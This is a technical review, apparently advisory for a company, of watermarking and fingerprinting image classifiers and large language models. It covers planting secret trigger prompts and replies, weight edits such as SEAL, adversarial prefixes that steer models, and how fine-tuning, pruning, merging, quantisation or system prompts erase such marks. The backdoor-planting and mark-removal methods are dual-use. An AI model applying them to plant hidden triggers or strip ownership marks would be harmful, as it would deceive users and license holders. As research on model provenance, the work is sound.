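The clearest evidence on image size comes from chest X-rays. *X-Mark* (Kulkarni, Guo and Huang, 2026) watermarks a dataset instead of a model. The owner alters some of the scans, and any network trained on them learns to react to the alteration. Like a model owner's trigger, the alteration has to survive downscaling, because scans often exceed 2,000 × 2,500 pixels and the networks in the study work at 224 × 224.

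Shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels, which removes fine detail. WaNet, which warps pictures slightly, had a success rate of only 16.81% on the X-rays. A solid block of pixels still worked every time, but a radiologist could see it. X-Mark trains its pattern with a penalty on fine detail, which spreads the change over larger areas. Its success rate was stable for networks with inputs from 1,024 × 1,024 down to 128 × 128 pixels, but dropped at 64 × 64 and 32 × 32. Model owners should therefore test their triggers with every resizing step that customers use, down to the smallest size.

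The study also illustrates why accuracy is a poor measure for real data, where one scan can show several diseases and some are rare. Researchers normally use a score that does not depend on a cut-off, but Kulkarni and colleagues had to choose a cut-off to calculate accuracy. The unmarked network scored 81.89%, the marked one 84.88%, and those with other marks between 80.69% and 84.28%. A watermark is unlikely to improve diagnosis by three points, so differences of this size probably reflect training and the cut-off.

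Second, X-rays look so alike that an unmarked network reacts to the triggers too. The test checks whether the trigger raises the probability of the secret label by more than 0.25. The average rise was 0.84 in marked networks and 0.26 in an unmarked one. The test didn't flag the unmarked network only because 100 pictures were too few to distinguish 0.26 from 0.25. With about 5,000 pictures, the same rise would have been significant at the 5% level, and the test would have wrongly identified the network as marked. Setting the margin halfway between 0.26 and 0.84, instead of at 0.25, would prevent this.

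The secret label in these experiments is "No Finding", meaning a healthy chest. Using it in a diagnostic product would plant the dangerous kind of error described earlier.

### Speech and faces

Trigger sets also work for speech if the model is a classifier. *Free Fine-tuning* (2022) leaves the protected model unchanged and attaches a small pretrained network that recognises the triggers. With one extra layer to convert audio into the shape of an image, the same small network worked on a model that identifies speakers from a fixed list. The combined model gave the expected answer for more than 92% of the triggers, while the original model did so for none. As with the signature checker described earlier, the watermark is lost if the attached network is removed.

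Speaker verification is harder because these systems decide whether two recordings come from the same person, usually someone who was not in the training data, so there is no permanent class to use as the secret label. *CBW* (2025), which marks speech datasets, reports that with a simple substitute the mark worked 99.5% of the time, but the equal error rate rose from 12.0% to 21.1%. This is the error rate when the system is set to wrongly accept strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the right person. Face recognition that compares two photographs has the same structure and probably the same problem. Most face results in the watermarking literature do not address it because they come from classifiers with a fixed list of people.

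Transcription models output text instead of choosing from a set of classes. *Speech Pattern based Black-box Model Watermarking for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021) explains that watermarking schemes for speech classifiers fail on these models partly because they predict each piece of the text independently, given the sound. A short trigger sound would then affect only the words near it. The paper's scheme, tested on DeepSpeech, spreads clips of the owner's voice over the whole recording and trains the model to output a sentence that hides the owner's identity in its wording.

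### Scaling up in stages

The company can find most of these problems before paying for a full-size test. Each stage adds one difficulty, so a failure shows which difficulty caused it.

| Stage | Data | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. More classes | CIFAR-10, then CIFAR-100, with the same network and training recipe | The loss grows by more than the variation between seeds |
| 2. Larger pictures | Imagenette or ImageNet100, with customers' resizing | A loss several times that on CIFAR, or triggers that stop working after resizing |
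| 3. Full size | ImageNet, with the mark added to a fully trained network | The interval for the loss crosses 0.5 points, or a class collapses |
| 4. Descendants | Fine-tuned customer models and useful surrogates of the stage 3 network | The mark appears only in copies more than five points below the source model |
| 5. Own data | The company's own pictures, rare classes included | Independent models score above chance, or a rare class loses accuracy |

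Stage 1 takes 12 training runs, three seeds per dataset with the mark and three without, or about 12 GPU-hours at the speed Lukas and colleagues measured. In stage 3, training the network takes 100 hours and embedding the mark usually adds less than two, so the company can try several schemes on one trained network. It should check the unmarked accuracy first. If a ResNet-50 scores 59% instead of about 75%, the company should fix the training before it measures how much accuracy the mark removes.

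Published ImageNet evidence is weakest for Stage 4. The company should plan for at least 500,000 queries per surrogate and discard any surrogate that fails to meet the five-point limit, even if its watermark is strong.

Stage 5 costs the most. Public networks can serve as independent models for ImageNet, but not for a private task, so the company has to train the 30 its specification requires. At 100 GPU-hours each, they take 3,000 GPU-hours, or about 1,300 dollars at the 2021 price. The company should train them on different portions of its data and from different pretrained weights, because 30 near-identical networks would make the threshold look safer than it is.

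## Marking large language models

Suppose the company also offers a language model with 8 billion weights, which it licenses to its 12 customers and may later publish. A language model continues a text one token at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software that runs it picks one. The company has to add the mark to the finished model, either by a short round of further training or by editing some weights directly. The comparison model is the same model before marking, so it needs no extra training.

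After a model's weights are released, other people modify them. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025), a study of passive fingerprints, gathered 90 further-trained and 24 quantised descendants of Llama-3-8B, and 103 further-trained and 64 quantised descendants of Mistral-7B-v0.3. Anyone running a copy also chooses a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's text) and sampling settings, which control how randomly each token is chosen. These choices change the answers without changing the weights, a problem that classifier owners don't have.

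### Benchmark suites in place of test accuracy

Researchers usually measure a language model's fidelity by running the marked and unmarked versions on several benchmarks. Common choices are MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), ARC Challenge (school science), HellaSwag (picking the likely continuation of a short description) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems).

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, used these four benchmarks and two others, with 100 questions from each. A model in which they had planted 1,024 fingerprints scored 7 points higher than the unmarked model on ARC, 1 point lower on HellaSwag and 2 points higher on average. With 100 questions and 50% accuracy, the standard error of one score is 5 points, and the average difference over the six benchmarks has a standard error of up to 2.7 points. The suite therefore could not have detected a loss of 0.5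 points, or even 2. The full MMLU test has about 14,000 questions, which reduces the standard error of one score to 0.4 points.

An average can also hide large changes on single tasks. Dai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, a scheme described below, tested three marked models on 15 tasks and call the average change negligible: 0.022 for a 64-bit mark and 0.058 for a 512-bit mark. These numbers are fractions and not percentage points. The COPA benchmark, for example, has 100 validation questions, and its reported change of exactly 0.010 in all three models is one question. In points, the changes look like this:

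| Benchmark | Change with 64 bits | Change with 512 bits |
|---|---|---|
| PiQA (everyday physics) | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.8 | 5.5 |
| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 3.2 | 15.1 |
| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | 4.5 | 12.4 |
| MMLU | 4.5 | 9.7 |
| Average of all 15 | 2.2 | 5.8 |

Some of this is noise, since the WSC validation set has only about 100 questions, but the MMLU change is much too large to be noise. Even the shortest mark fails the company's limit of 0.5 points.

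Benchmark suites also miss changes in behaviour that they don't test. A multiple-choice score depends only on which option the model rates highest, so it can stay the same while the model's free text gets worse or the model starts refusing requests it used to accept. Planted fingerprints are most likely to do damage on prompts that resemble the secret ones, and a public benchmark may contain no such prompts. The company should write a few hundred of them and compare the two models' answers side by side.

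### Why random answers do harm

The simplest planted fingerprint pairs a strange prompt with a strange reply. In Instructional Fingerprinting, a scheme from 2024, eight prompts made of garbled strings all lead to one fixed response. Rare strings hardly affect ordinary use, but a service running the model can easily spot and refuse them. Natural questions are harder to filter, so an owner would prefer them.

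However, training a model to give a random reply to a natural question damages its performance. Training minimises $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the desired token. The loss starts at 13.8 for a random word with a probability of one in a million, compared with 3.5 for a word with a probability of 3%. Making the improbable word the most likely one takes larger changes to the weights, which the model also uses to answer similar questions from ordinary users. The damage grows with each fingerprint, and this, more than any shortage of weights, explains why earlier schemes stopped at a few hundred. As late as September 2025, *PREE* (2025) treated an increase from 100 to 500 fingerprints as a test of scale.

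### Perinucleus sampling

Nasery and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2025 with a scheme called Scalable Fingerprinting. The owner picks replies that the model already finds plausible but would rarely give. The name of the method, Perinucleus sampling, comes from nucleus sampling, a common way to generate text in which the software draws only from the most probable tokens. To find a reply, the owner sorts the tokens by probability, $p_{(1)} \geq p_{(2)} \geq \dots$, and finds the smallest group whose probabilities add up to a chosen share $t$:

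$$r = \min\Big\{j : \sum_{i=1}^{j} p_{(i)} \geq t\Big\}$$

These $r$ tokens are the nucleus. The owner then picks one of the $k$ next most likely tokens uniformly at random. For example, suppose the prompt is "The best season to plant tulips is", $t$ is 80% and $k = 3$. If the model gives "autumn" a probability of 60%, "fall" 25%, "late" 5%, "early" 3% and "spring" 2%, the nucleus is "autumn" and "fall", and the owner picks from "late", "early" and "spring". None of these would look bizarre to a reader, though "spring" is the wrong season.

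Two regularisers limit the harm from training on these pairs. One is weight averaging. During training the owner pulls the current weights $\theta$ back towards the original weights $\theta_0$:

$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\,\theta + \lambda\,\theta_0$$

A larger $\lambda$ protects the model's other abilities but makes it learn the marks more slowly. The other regulariser mixes the fingerprint pairs with ordinary text that the unmarked model wrote, so that training penalises the model for departing from its usual answers.

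With this method Nasery and colleagues put 24,576 fingerprints into Llama-3.1-8B, about a hundred times as many as existing schemes allowed, and report no loss of utility. That is one fingerprint for every 325,000 weights, so the model has plenty of room for them. They also report that the fingerprints persisted after supervised fine-tuning on standard post-training data, but this is less certain because a later test of a similar implementation, described below, gave a different result.

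### Bounding false matches

An independent model may also answer "spring". The chance that it matches many of the owner's replies has a simple upper bound, because the owner drew each reply at random from $k$ candidates. Whatever the independent model answers, it agrees with that draw with probability at most $1/k$. For $M$ fingerprints, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent random events strays from its average, gives

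$$P(\text{at least } m \text{ matches}) \leq \exp\left(-\frac{2}{M}\Big(m - \frac{M}{k}\Big)^2\right) \qquad \text{for } m > M/k$$

With $k = 3$, $M = 100$ and $m = 60$, an independent model matches at most 33.3 replies on average. Since $m$ exceeds this average by 26.7, whose square is 711, the bound is $e^{-14.2}$, or about 7 in 10 million. The exact binomial calculation gives about 4 in 100 million, so the bound is conservative. Real independent models should match even less often, because their most likely answer is probably in the owner's nucleus, which never contains the secret reply.

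For the classifier's trigger set, the company had to assume that independent models don't favour the secret labels, an assumption that can fail, as in the example of the relabelled sharks. Here the randomness comes from the owner's draw, so the bound holds even for a very similar model, including the unmarked parent. The bound requires that the draw was random and that the owner registered it before seeing the suspect model. Otherwise a dishonest accuser could pick the pairs that happen to match.

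### Why a few hundred marks are not enough

At $k = 3$ a chance match is common, so a small set proves little. This is what the bound demands for a false-positive rate of one in a million:

| Fingerprints tested | Matches required | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | impossible | – |
| 20 | 19 | 95% |
| 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 250 | 125 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 417 | 42% |

Ten matches out of ten would happen by chance once in 59,049 cases. With 1,000 fingerprints, the owner can still prove that a model is a copy after a customer's fine-tuning removes more than half of them.

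Fingerprints also get used up, because any host can filter a prompt once the company has shown it in a dispute. If each dispute uses 250 fingerprints, 24,576 are enough for 98 disputes and 500 are enough for two.

Each customer needs its own set of fingerprints, which increases the total required. If each of the 12 customers has 2,048 fingerprints, the company can test each customer's copy eight times. Identifying an unknown copy then takes up to 12 × 250 = 3,000 queries. Combining several customers' copies may remove fingerprints that only one of them holds, so the company should also plant some that several customers share. The company must repeat the training for every copy. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) tries to avoid this by using a text prompt to generate the weights that carry a fingerprint. Its fingerprints survived quantisation, and most survived fine-tuning on general instructions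 and on medical conversations.

### Planted fingerprints in deployed models

*LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) argues that fixed pairs of prompts and replies stop being detectable after common changes to the model. Sun and colleagues tested this in September 2026 on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights and a Llama-3.2 model with 3 billion. The schemes they tested included their own, PROSE, and Chain & Hash, which uses a hash function to assign one of 256 fixed replies to each of ten secret questions. Each cell in the table below gives the number of successful ownership tests.

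| Change | Instructional Fingerprinting (8 marks) | Chain & Hash (10) | Perinucleus (1,024) | PROSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four system prompts | 11 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| 8-bit quantisation | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 4-bit quantisation | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 20% of weights pruned | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 50% of weights pruned | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
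| Fine-tuning (3B Qwen only) | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The Perinucleus fingerprints passed every test of temperature and other sampling settings. Their failure under system prompts is the most worrying result, since almost every commercial service uses a system prompt. The prompts tested were ordinary. One told the model to acknowledge the question before answering, and another told it to advertise the name of a chatbot. A fingerprint in the opening words of a reply is probably lost when the reply has to open differently. An owner could train the fingerprints under a variety of system prompts and then test them under new ones.

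The fine-tuning result is weaker evidence than it looks. Sun and colleagues built their own version of the scheme, trained it with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights, and took the ordinary text from a public dataset, Dolly, instead of from the model. The 1,024 secret prompts also came from Dolly, which was one of the four datasets used for the later fine-tuning. In that test, the customer was in effect training the model on the secret prompts with their normal answers. This overlap does not explain the failures on the other three datasets. At a minimum, the company should not take its secret prompts from public datasets.

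Results in PREE suggest that a large set of marks is not inherently fragile. Of 250 marks in an 8-billion-weight Llama 3, 93% worked at first and 52% to 69% after fine-tuning on four datasets. Of 500 marks, 96% worked at first and 89% to 92% afterwards. Surprisingly, the larger set lasted better, perhaps because it received more training.

Model merging, which averages the weights of two models to combine their skills, is common among users of open models. Two studies from January 2026 disagree about how well Instructional Fingerprinting survives it. *KinGuard* (2026) merged a marked LLaMA2-7B with a mathematics model and found that Instructional Fingerprinting and Chain & Hash lost their marks quickly, while its own mark, embedded as a body of knowledge, stayed near 100%. *DNF* (2026) tested Mistral-7B and found that marks with purely natural prompts had largely vanished at an equal mix,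 but Instructional Fingerprinting held up much better because its rare strings have less to do with the model's ordinary behaviour. The studies used different base models and merging partners, and either difference could explain the disagreement. A licensor should merge its own model with a few popular partners and check whether the mark survives.

### Marks that cover a whole subject

PROSE did best in these tests partly because it does not rely on secret prompts. Its watermark is a pattern in the model's answers to any question on a chosen subject, such as arithmetic. The owner writes four private sentence structures for the conclusion of an answer, such as one in which a calculation "comes to" a number. A stronger model (DeepSeek-v4-pro) then writes 500 worked answers that end with these structures, and software checks that each conclusion fits. The owner trains the model on these answers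 together with 500 ordinary examples. To check for the watermark, the owner asks 100 new arithmetic questions and counts the conclusions that fit the structures.

Unmarked versions of the three models produced no matches in 100 questions each. Sun and colleagues conclude with 95% confidence that these unmarked models match on less than 2.95% of answers. By Hoeffding's inequality, requiring 22 matches out of 100 then keeps the false positive rate below one in 1,000. Meeting the company's limit of one in a million would take 30. Marked models produced 96 to 100 matches on arithmetic, far above either threshold.

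The habit can also pass to models trained on the marked model's answers. When only 50 of 1,000 training examples were arithmetic questions, the new model scored 57, and every scheme based on fixed pairs failed. With no arithmetic examples, PROSE failed too.

These results all come from the team that invented PROSE, and three unmarked models are too few for a good control group. A developer whose training data favours the same phrasing could score well above 3%, so the company would want to run the 100 questions on its 30 independent models first. The mark's effect on utility is also unclear. The version with a medical mark gained 13 points on arithmetic, which the mark can hardly have caused. More likely, training on worked answers from a stronger model improved its arithmetic, or the 100 questions were too few. To isolate the mark's effect on utility, the owner should compare the marked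 model with one trained on the same answers without the private structures.

### SEAL

A company that can inspect the suspect model's weights can also use methods such as the rewriting method of Fernandez and colleagues, which changes almost nothing in the output. SEAL, by Dai and colleagues, writes a message into the model's representations of facts it has already learned. For each bit, the owner picks a fact that the model completes correctly with high confidence, such as "Paris, capital of, France", and draws two random vectors at right angles, $v_0$ and $v_1$. To write a 1, the owner shifts the model's internal representation of "Paris" towards $v_1$.

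For fact $i$, with subject $s_i$, relation $r_i$ and object $o_i$, the owner looks for the shift $\delta_i$ that minimises

$$-\log P(o_i \mid s_i, r_i;\, \delta_i) + \lambda_1\, \mathrm{KL}(y_i \,\|\, p_i) + \lambda_2\, \|p_i - y_i\|^2$$

The first term keeps the answer "France". In the others, $p_i$ describes how closely the shifted representation aligns with each of the vectors for all bits, and $y_i$ is 1 for the correct vector and 0 for the rest. KL is a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. The owner then builds the shifts into one weight matrix in a single step:

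$$\Delta W = \Big(\sum_i \delta_i k_i^{\top}\Big)\Big(C + \sum_i k_i k_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

Here $k_i$ is the input that the matrix receives for fact $i$, and $C$ summarises its inputs on ordinary text, so that the update disturbs its handling of that text as little as possible. To read a bit, the verifier checks whether the representation of "Paris" is closer to $v_0$ or $v_1$. The whole process took about five minutes for a 64-bit mark.

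Dai and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 14 billion weights. With access to the weights, they read the watermark with an average error below 1% of the bits after fine-tuning, 8-bit quantisation and merging. They require a perfect match for ownership claims, which seems needlessly strict when one bit in 64 sometimes flips. Allowing 8 wrong bits out of 64 would still keep the probability of a chance match at about 3 in 10 billion, if independent models give random bits.

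The modifications were fairly mild, though. By default they affected only layers 5 to 10, while a customer who fine-tunes usually changes every layer. The merged models were 70% the marked model and 30% a fine-tuned version of it, so both parts probably carried the mark.

SEAL can also work without the weights, but it needs the model's raw scores for a chosen list of tokens, and the stranger's service may return only text. The shift towards $v_1$ slightly biases these scores. Fine-tuning moves the bias, so the verifier first sends some other facts to the suspect and the marked original and uses the difference to correct the expected pattern. On five models, this correction reduced the share of wrong bits from between 5% and 16% to at most 1.6%. Merging was the hardest case, with 4.1% of a 256-bit message wrong. SEAL doesn't meet the company's specification because it reduces the model's accuracy.

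### Targeted counterfactual fingerprinting

If the company has already published its model unmarked, it can only use a passive fingerprint. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*, from August 2026, uses multiple-choice questions to avoid the difficulty of comparing free text. For each question, the owner picks an answer to which the model assigns a very low probability, then searches for a prefix, often a meaningless string of tokens, that makes the model choose it. The same prefix tends to produce that answer in models derived from the source, but mostly not in independent ones.

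The search stops once the prefix is strong enough. If $q$ is the probability of the target answer $t$, and $L = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, the strength of a fingerprint is

$$\Gamma = \min\{L(\text{with prefix}),\; -L(\text{without prefix})\}$$

A $\Gamma$ of 2 means that the target's probability rose from at most 12% to at least 88%. A higher $\Gamma$ can be counterproductive, because very strong prefixes also start to influence independent models.

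The test used 20 questions per source model, with sources of 1.7 to 8 billion weights. The method's average AUC was 0.986, meaning that a descendant scored higher than an independent model in almost 99% of pairs. The best earlier method reached 0.913. The scores themselves look less impressive:

| Source model | Source itself | Descendants (mean) | Independent models (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B Instruct | 100% | 68% | 10% |
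| Qwen3-1.7B Base | 90% | 67% | 31% |
| Llama3-8B | 65% | 45% | 29% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 60% | 43% | 16% |

With four options, guessing matches 25% of targets on average. To reach the company's false-positive rate of one in a million, a suspect would have to match 16 of 20 targets, or 80%. The average descendant falls short of this threshold for all four sources, and so do the Llama and Mistral source models themselves. A good ranking helps the company choose which suspects to investigate, but it doesn't prove that any one of them is a descendant. If descendants match 45% of targets and independent models match 25%, the company needs roughly 200 questions. Computing the prefixes at 20 minutes each would take almost three days, which a company could easily manage.

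The signal nearly disappeared through a commercial service. Llama-3-8B-Instruct matched 29.4% of the targets, equivalent to 5 out of 17, and a model that guesses does at least as well 43% of the time. The study still reports a perfect AUC here because the three independent models scored even lower.

The method did better with a copy trained on a model's answers. After Llama-2-7B was trained on 2,472 of Mistral's multiple-choice answers, its AUC rose from 0.31 to 0.88 and its agreement with Mistral rose from 49% to 68%. The method also withstood merging, although that test merged a Qwen model with the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Because the owner embeds nothing in the model, anyone with the weights can prepare similar prefixes, so the owner would have to register its prefixes before release.

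### Released models, and where the evidence stops

At least one marked language model has already leaked. In VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, calls the file leaked in January 2024 "quantised (and watermarked)". The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* identifies it as Miqu-1-70B, which Mistral had built on Llama 2. Mensch did not say what kind of mark it was or whether it had helped to trace the leak. Sentient, an organisation that promotes community-owned AI, calls its model Dobby "fingerprinted" in a press release.

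Neither case shows how well a mark works at that size. The tests of planted fingerprints above and those of targeted counterfactual fingerprinting stop at 8 billion weights, and those of SEAL stop at 14 billion. Only the rewriting method has results for 70 billion, and those concern how long marking takes. DeepSeek-R1, whose weights have been public since January 2025, has 671 billion. A larger model has more room for marks, so fidelity may well be easier to preserve, but nobody has shown that fingerprints in such a model survive the fine-tuning and 4-bit quantisation that its users routinely apply.

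## Testing the marked model before release

Published results describe other people's networks, so the company still has to show that its own marked classifier meets its specification. A sensible order is to check that the mark preserves accuracy, that verification does not find it in independent models, and that it survives ordinary handling, then to measure cost, and finally to have someone who did not embed the mark try to verify it.

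The fidelity test comes first because a model that has lost too much accuracy needs a new mark, which makes any other results for the old file useless. The test on independent models comes next because it sets the detection threshold. Without a threshold, nobody can say whether a mark that has dropped to 30% has survived, and a company that sets the threshold late will be tempted to choose one that its model passes. The rehearsal comes last because it needs the final file. After any change to the weights, including a second attempt with a new key, the company has to start again from the first test.

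| Test | What to record | What to keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Hashes of the tested files, random seeds, each model's answer to every test picture | The unmarked weights |
| Independent models | Where each model came from, its number of matches, the threshold and the date of choosing it | The triggers and expected answers |
| Ordinary handling | Software versions, learning rates, epochs, accuracy and matches before and after | Each customer's message, and the modified copies |
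| Cost | Graphics card, hours, memory, number of runs | The key, if an outside laboratory does the timing |
| Rehearsal | The verifier's verdicts, the time taken, every question the verifier had to ask | The sealed packet with the key and triggers |

The unmarked weights need the most protection, because a leaked copy carries no mark. The company should also run the independent models on its own machines, since triggers sent to an outside online service end up in that service's logs.

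MPAI's test method assumes that a scheme performs the same with any secret key. But a scheme that passes with one key can do worse with another, so the company should test the key and the 12 messages that it will ship.

### MPAI's measurements

The most systematic public data on ordinary handling come from the third MPAI specification, which tests three techniques on two CIFAR-10 classifiers, VGG16 and the very small residual network ResNet8. The first is a parameter watermark of the kind Uchida and colleagues introduced, which MPAI calls regularisation-term watermarking. The second is a trigger set like that of Adi and colleagues. In the third, No-Constraint Traceability, the owner overwrites weights at secret positions and later checks whether a suspect model's weights at those positions correlate with the stored values.

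MPAI reports the effect of embedding as a relative "impact":

$$\text{impact} = \frac{|P_{\text{unmarked}} - P_{\text{marked}}|}{P_{\text{unmarked}}} \times 100$$

For classifiers, $P$ is the classification error, the share of pictures the network gets wrong. MPAI's tables label the column "Top-1 accuracy", but the same kind of ratio exceeds 700% for some damaged networks, and accuracy cannot fall by more than 100%. MPAI also uses this ratio to measure the effect of later changes, comparing the marked network before and after them.

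The ratio is hard to interpret without the original error, which can be estimated. A network that guesses among ten classes is wrong 90% of the time. Pruning 90% of VGG16's weights raised its error by 763%, to 8.63 times the original. If the pruned network was guessing, the original error was about 10.4%. The same reasoning gives about 19% for ResNet8. The table uses these estimates to convert the regularisation-term results into points of accuracy.

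| Change to the marked network | VGG16: rise in error | In points | ResNet8: rise in error | In points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, a tenth of the weights' spread | 1.7% | 0.2 | 19% | 3.6 |
| Ten more epochs of training | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 8 bits per weight | 0.7% | 0.1 | 0% | 0 |
| 6 bits | 1.3% | 0.1 | 1.7% | 0.3 |
| 4 bits | 9.4% | 1.0 | 13% | 2.5 |
| 20% of weights pruned | 0.5% | 0.1 | 3.1% | 0.6 |
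| 50% pruned | 10.9% | 1.1 | 73% | 14 |
| 80% pruned | 476% | 50 | 335% | 64 |

Every bit of the watermark was correct in every row of the table. With half its weights pruned, ResNet8 misclassifies about a third of images, so a customer would reject the model long before the owner lost the watermark.

The fine-tuning row is weaker evidence than it looks. MPAI resumed training for up to ten epochs, and the error did not change in either network, which suggests that the weights hardly moved. A customer would normally train on new pictures, which would change the weights more.

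The trigger set was less durable in the small network. When quantized to 4 bits, ResNet8 gave the secret label for 54% of the triggers. With half its weights pruned, it did so for only 30%, below the 40% that MPAI requires, and its error had risen by 161%. MPAI's limit is stricter than needed to rule out chance matches, since with ten classes and random labels, 28 matches out of 100 are enough for a one-in-a-million false-positive rate. VGG16 kept 93% of its triggers after the same pruning, assuming the two VGG16 columns in the published table were swapped, because as printed they give impossible success rates of 600% and more.

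The watermark stored in weights at secret positions stayed detectable under every change, but quantising the VGG16 networks that carried it to 4 bits raised their error by at least 734%. The VGG16 with the regularisation-term watermark lost only about one point of accuracy at 4 bits. Two networks with the same architecture and dataset can therefore respond very differently to the same quantisation, so the company has to test the file it will ship.

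### The limits of small networks and relative impact

Embedding the regularisation-term mark at its standard strength had an impact of 2% on VGG16 and 5% on ResNet8, or roughly 0.2 points and 1 point of accuracy. For an ImageNet classifier with 76% accuracy, the company's limit of 0.5 points corresponds to an impact of about 2%, so a 5% impact like the one on ResNet8 would exceed it.

These impacts may be mostly noise. At a tenth of the standard strength, the mark was too weak to read properly, with 14% of the bits wrong in VGG16 and 25% in ResNet8, yet the impacts were still 5% and 7%. The formula also takes the absolute value, so a gain in accuracy gives the same impact as an equal loss. An owner using MPAI's format should report the signed difference in percentage points alongside the impact.

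Network size also matters. Overwriting 16,144 weights in epoch 90 had an impact of 1% on VGG16 and 175% on ResNet8 (192% in MPAI's own summary). A small network probably has too few spare weights to absorb that many changes. An ImageNet classifier or a language model may have many more, in which case MPAI's ResNet8 results would overstate the loss of accuracy. In other respects the tests are too easy, with ten classes, tiny pictures and no change of task. The handling results cover only the two classifiers. For image segmentation, image generation and upscaling, MPAI measured only how much No-Constraint Traceability changed output quality.

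### Trigger sets after longer fine-tuning

Ngo and colleagues ran a more severe fine-tuning test. They fine-tuned their CIFAR-10 classifiers for 50 epochs on the 30% of the training pictures they had held back, at learning rates of 0.0001, 0.0005 and 0.001. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. All five trigger-set schemes became less successful during fine-tuning, and none was consistently the best across trigger types, learning rates and labelling methods.

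Triggers that shared one label usually lasted longer than triggers with several labels, though a shared label raises the risk of a false accusation.

Low learning rates explain some of the older, more optimistic results. Gan, Li and colleagues point out in *Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability* that researchers had often tested fine-tuning only at rates such as 0.001 or 0.0001. Their own tests started at 0.05, and the success rate of an ordinary trigger-set mark fell to a low level while the model stayed accurate. A claim that a mark "survives fine-tuning" therefore means little without the learning rate, the number of epochs and the data.

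Retraining can sometimes restore a faded mark. When Ngo and colleagues retrained the fine-tuned networks on the original training pictures, without any triggers, the success rate rose again, in some cases to 100%. This worked best after fine-tuning at the lowest rate and with triggers unrelated to the task. It did not work on surrogates trained from the model's answers. An owner could use this method against a service that lets clients fine-tune the hosted model, but would first have to retrain several independent models in the same way and show that their success rates stay at chance.

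### Tests on larger models in 2026

*Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) compares five ways to plant fingerprints in Qwen3.5-9B, a language model with about 9 billion weights. The table shows watermark success rates in per cent.

| Method | Unmodified | Tuned on general instructions | Tuned on mathematics | 8 bits | 4 bits | 30% pruned | 40% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 49 | 52 | 60 | 67 | 53 | 37 | 7 |
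| AlphaEdit | 70 | 53 | 59 | 65 | 63 | 35 | 8 |
| PREE | 90 | 67 | 74 | 78 | 71 | 48 | 7 |
| FPEdit | 95 | 78 | 85 | 90 | 88 | 60 | 8 |
| MCEdit | 98 | 83 | 92 | 92 | 92 | 63 | 11 |

All five methods kept most of their fingerprints through quantisation and fine-tuning, and lost nearly all of them between 30% and 40% pruning. Whether that loss counts as a failure depends on how well the pruned model still works, so an owner should record a benchmark score beside every success rate. The LoRA marks worked more often after 8-bit quantisation than before. There is no reason to expect quantisation to cause this, so differences of a few points between methods are probably noise.

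In *SAME*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried a different kind of mark on Qwen3-8B. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, before processing it. The researchers gave every token a second, secret embedding and trained the model to answer questions equally well with either set. They also trained it to answer 20 specific questions with a secret word, but only when the questions were given through the secret embeddings. The model still gave the secret word every time after being fine-tuned separately on each of several datasets.

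The older marks in this comparison did worse, with one at 10.87% on exam questions, but Song and colleagues had inserted those marks using the same datasets they tested them on. A low figure may mean that the mark was never successfully inserted, rather than that fine-tuning removed it. The utility figures are also hard to use because the marked model scored 95.31% on classifying news and the unmarked one 82.22%, a gain that probably comes from training on the task. The verifier must feed embeddings directly into the suspect model, so the mark can't be checked through an ordinary online service.

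Four-bit quantisation damaged both marks and models in two other tests. *VertMark* (2026), a scheme for language models in specialised fields, reports much weaker verification in several 4-bit settings and severe damage to the models that generate text. In *Cert-LAS* (2026), which marks text-to-image models, verification succeeded every time after moderate quantisation and pruning. The success rate dropped markedly only at the most aggressive 4-bit setting, where image quality had already collapsed.

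Replacing a model's output layer can remove its watermark without damaging the rest of the model. *MeMark* (2026) tested this on spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in pulses. Resetting and retraining the output layer removed a mark carried in the model's answers, but a mark in its internal signals was read without bit errors as long as the other layers stayed frozen. Adapting a classifier to new classes involves this change, so owners who allow it should include it in their tests of ordinary handling.

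### Measuring the cost

MPAI's method measures the memory that embedding requires, the time per epoch, the number of epochs needed to embed the mark and the time the marked network takes to answer a query. For verification, it measures time and memory.

In MPAI's tests, the regularisation-term mark and the trigger set were each in place after about 500 training batches. The regularisation term lengthened training by 16.67% and the trigger set by 62.69%, so a 100-hour run would take about 17 or 63 hours longer if the owner embedded the mark throughout. The regularisation term's percentage should be smaller on ImageNet's larger images. Its penalty adds one matrix multiplication per batch, and the time this takes depends on the marked layer, not on image size, while the rest of the work grows with image size. An owner who adds the mark to a finished network has to run only the extra batches.

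More computation does not always improve verification. *Cert-LAS* repeated its check with different numbers of random samples, and the success rate was 0.676 in the shortest run (0.23 hours) and 0.670 in the longest (22.17 hours). The company should find the smallest number of samples that gives a stable answer and include it in the instructions for verifiers.

### Rehearsing the verification

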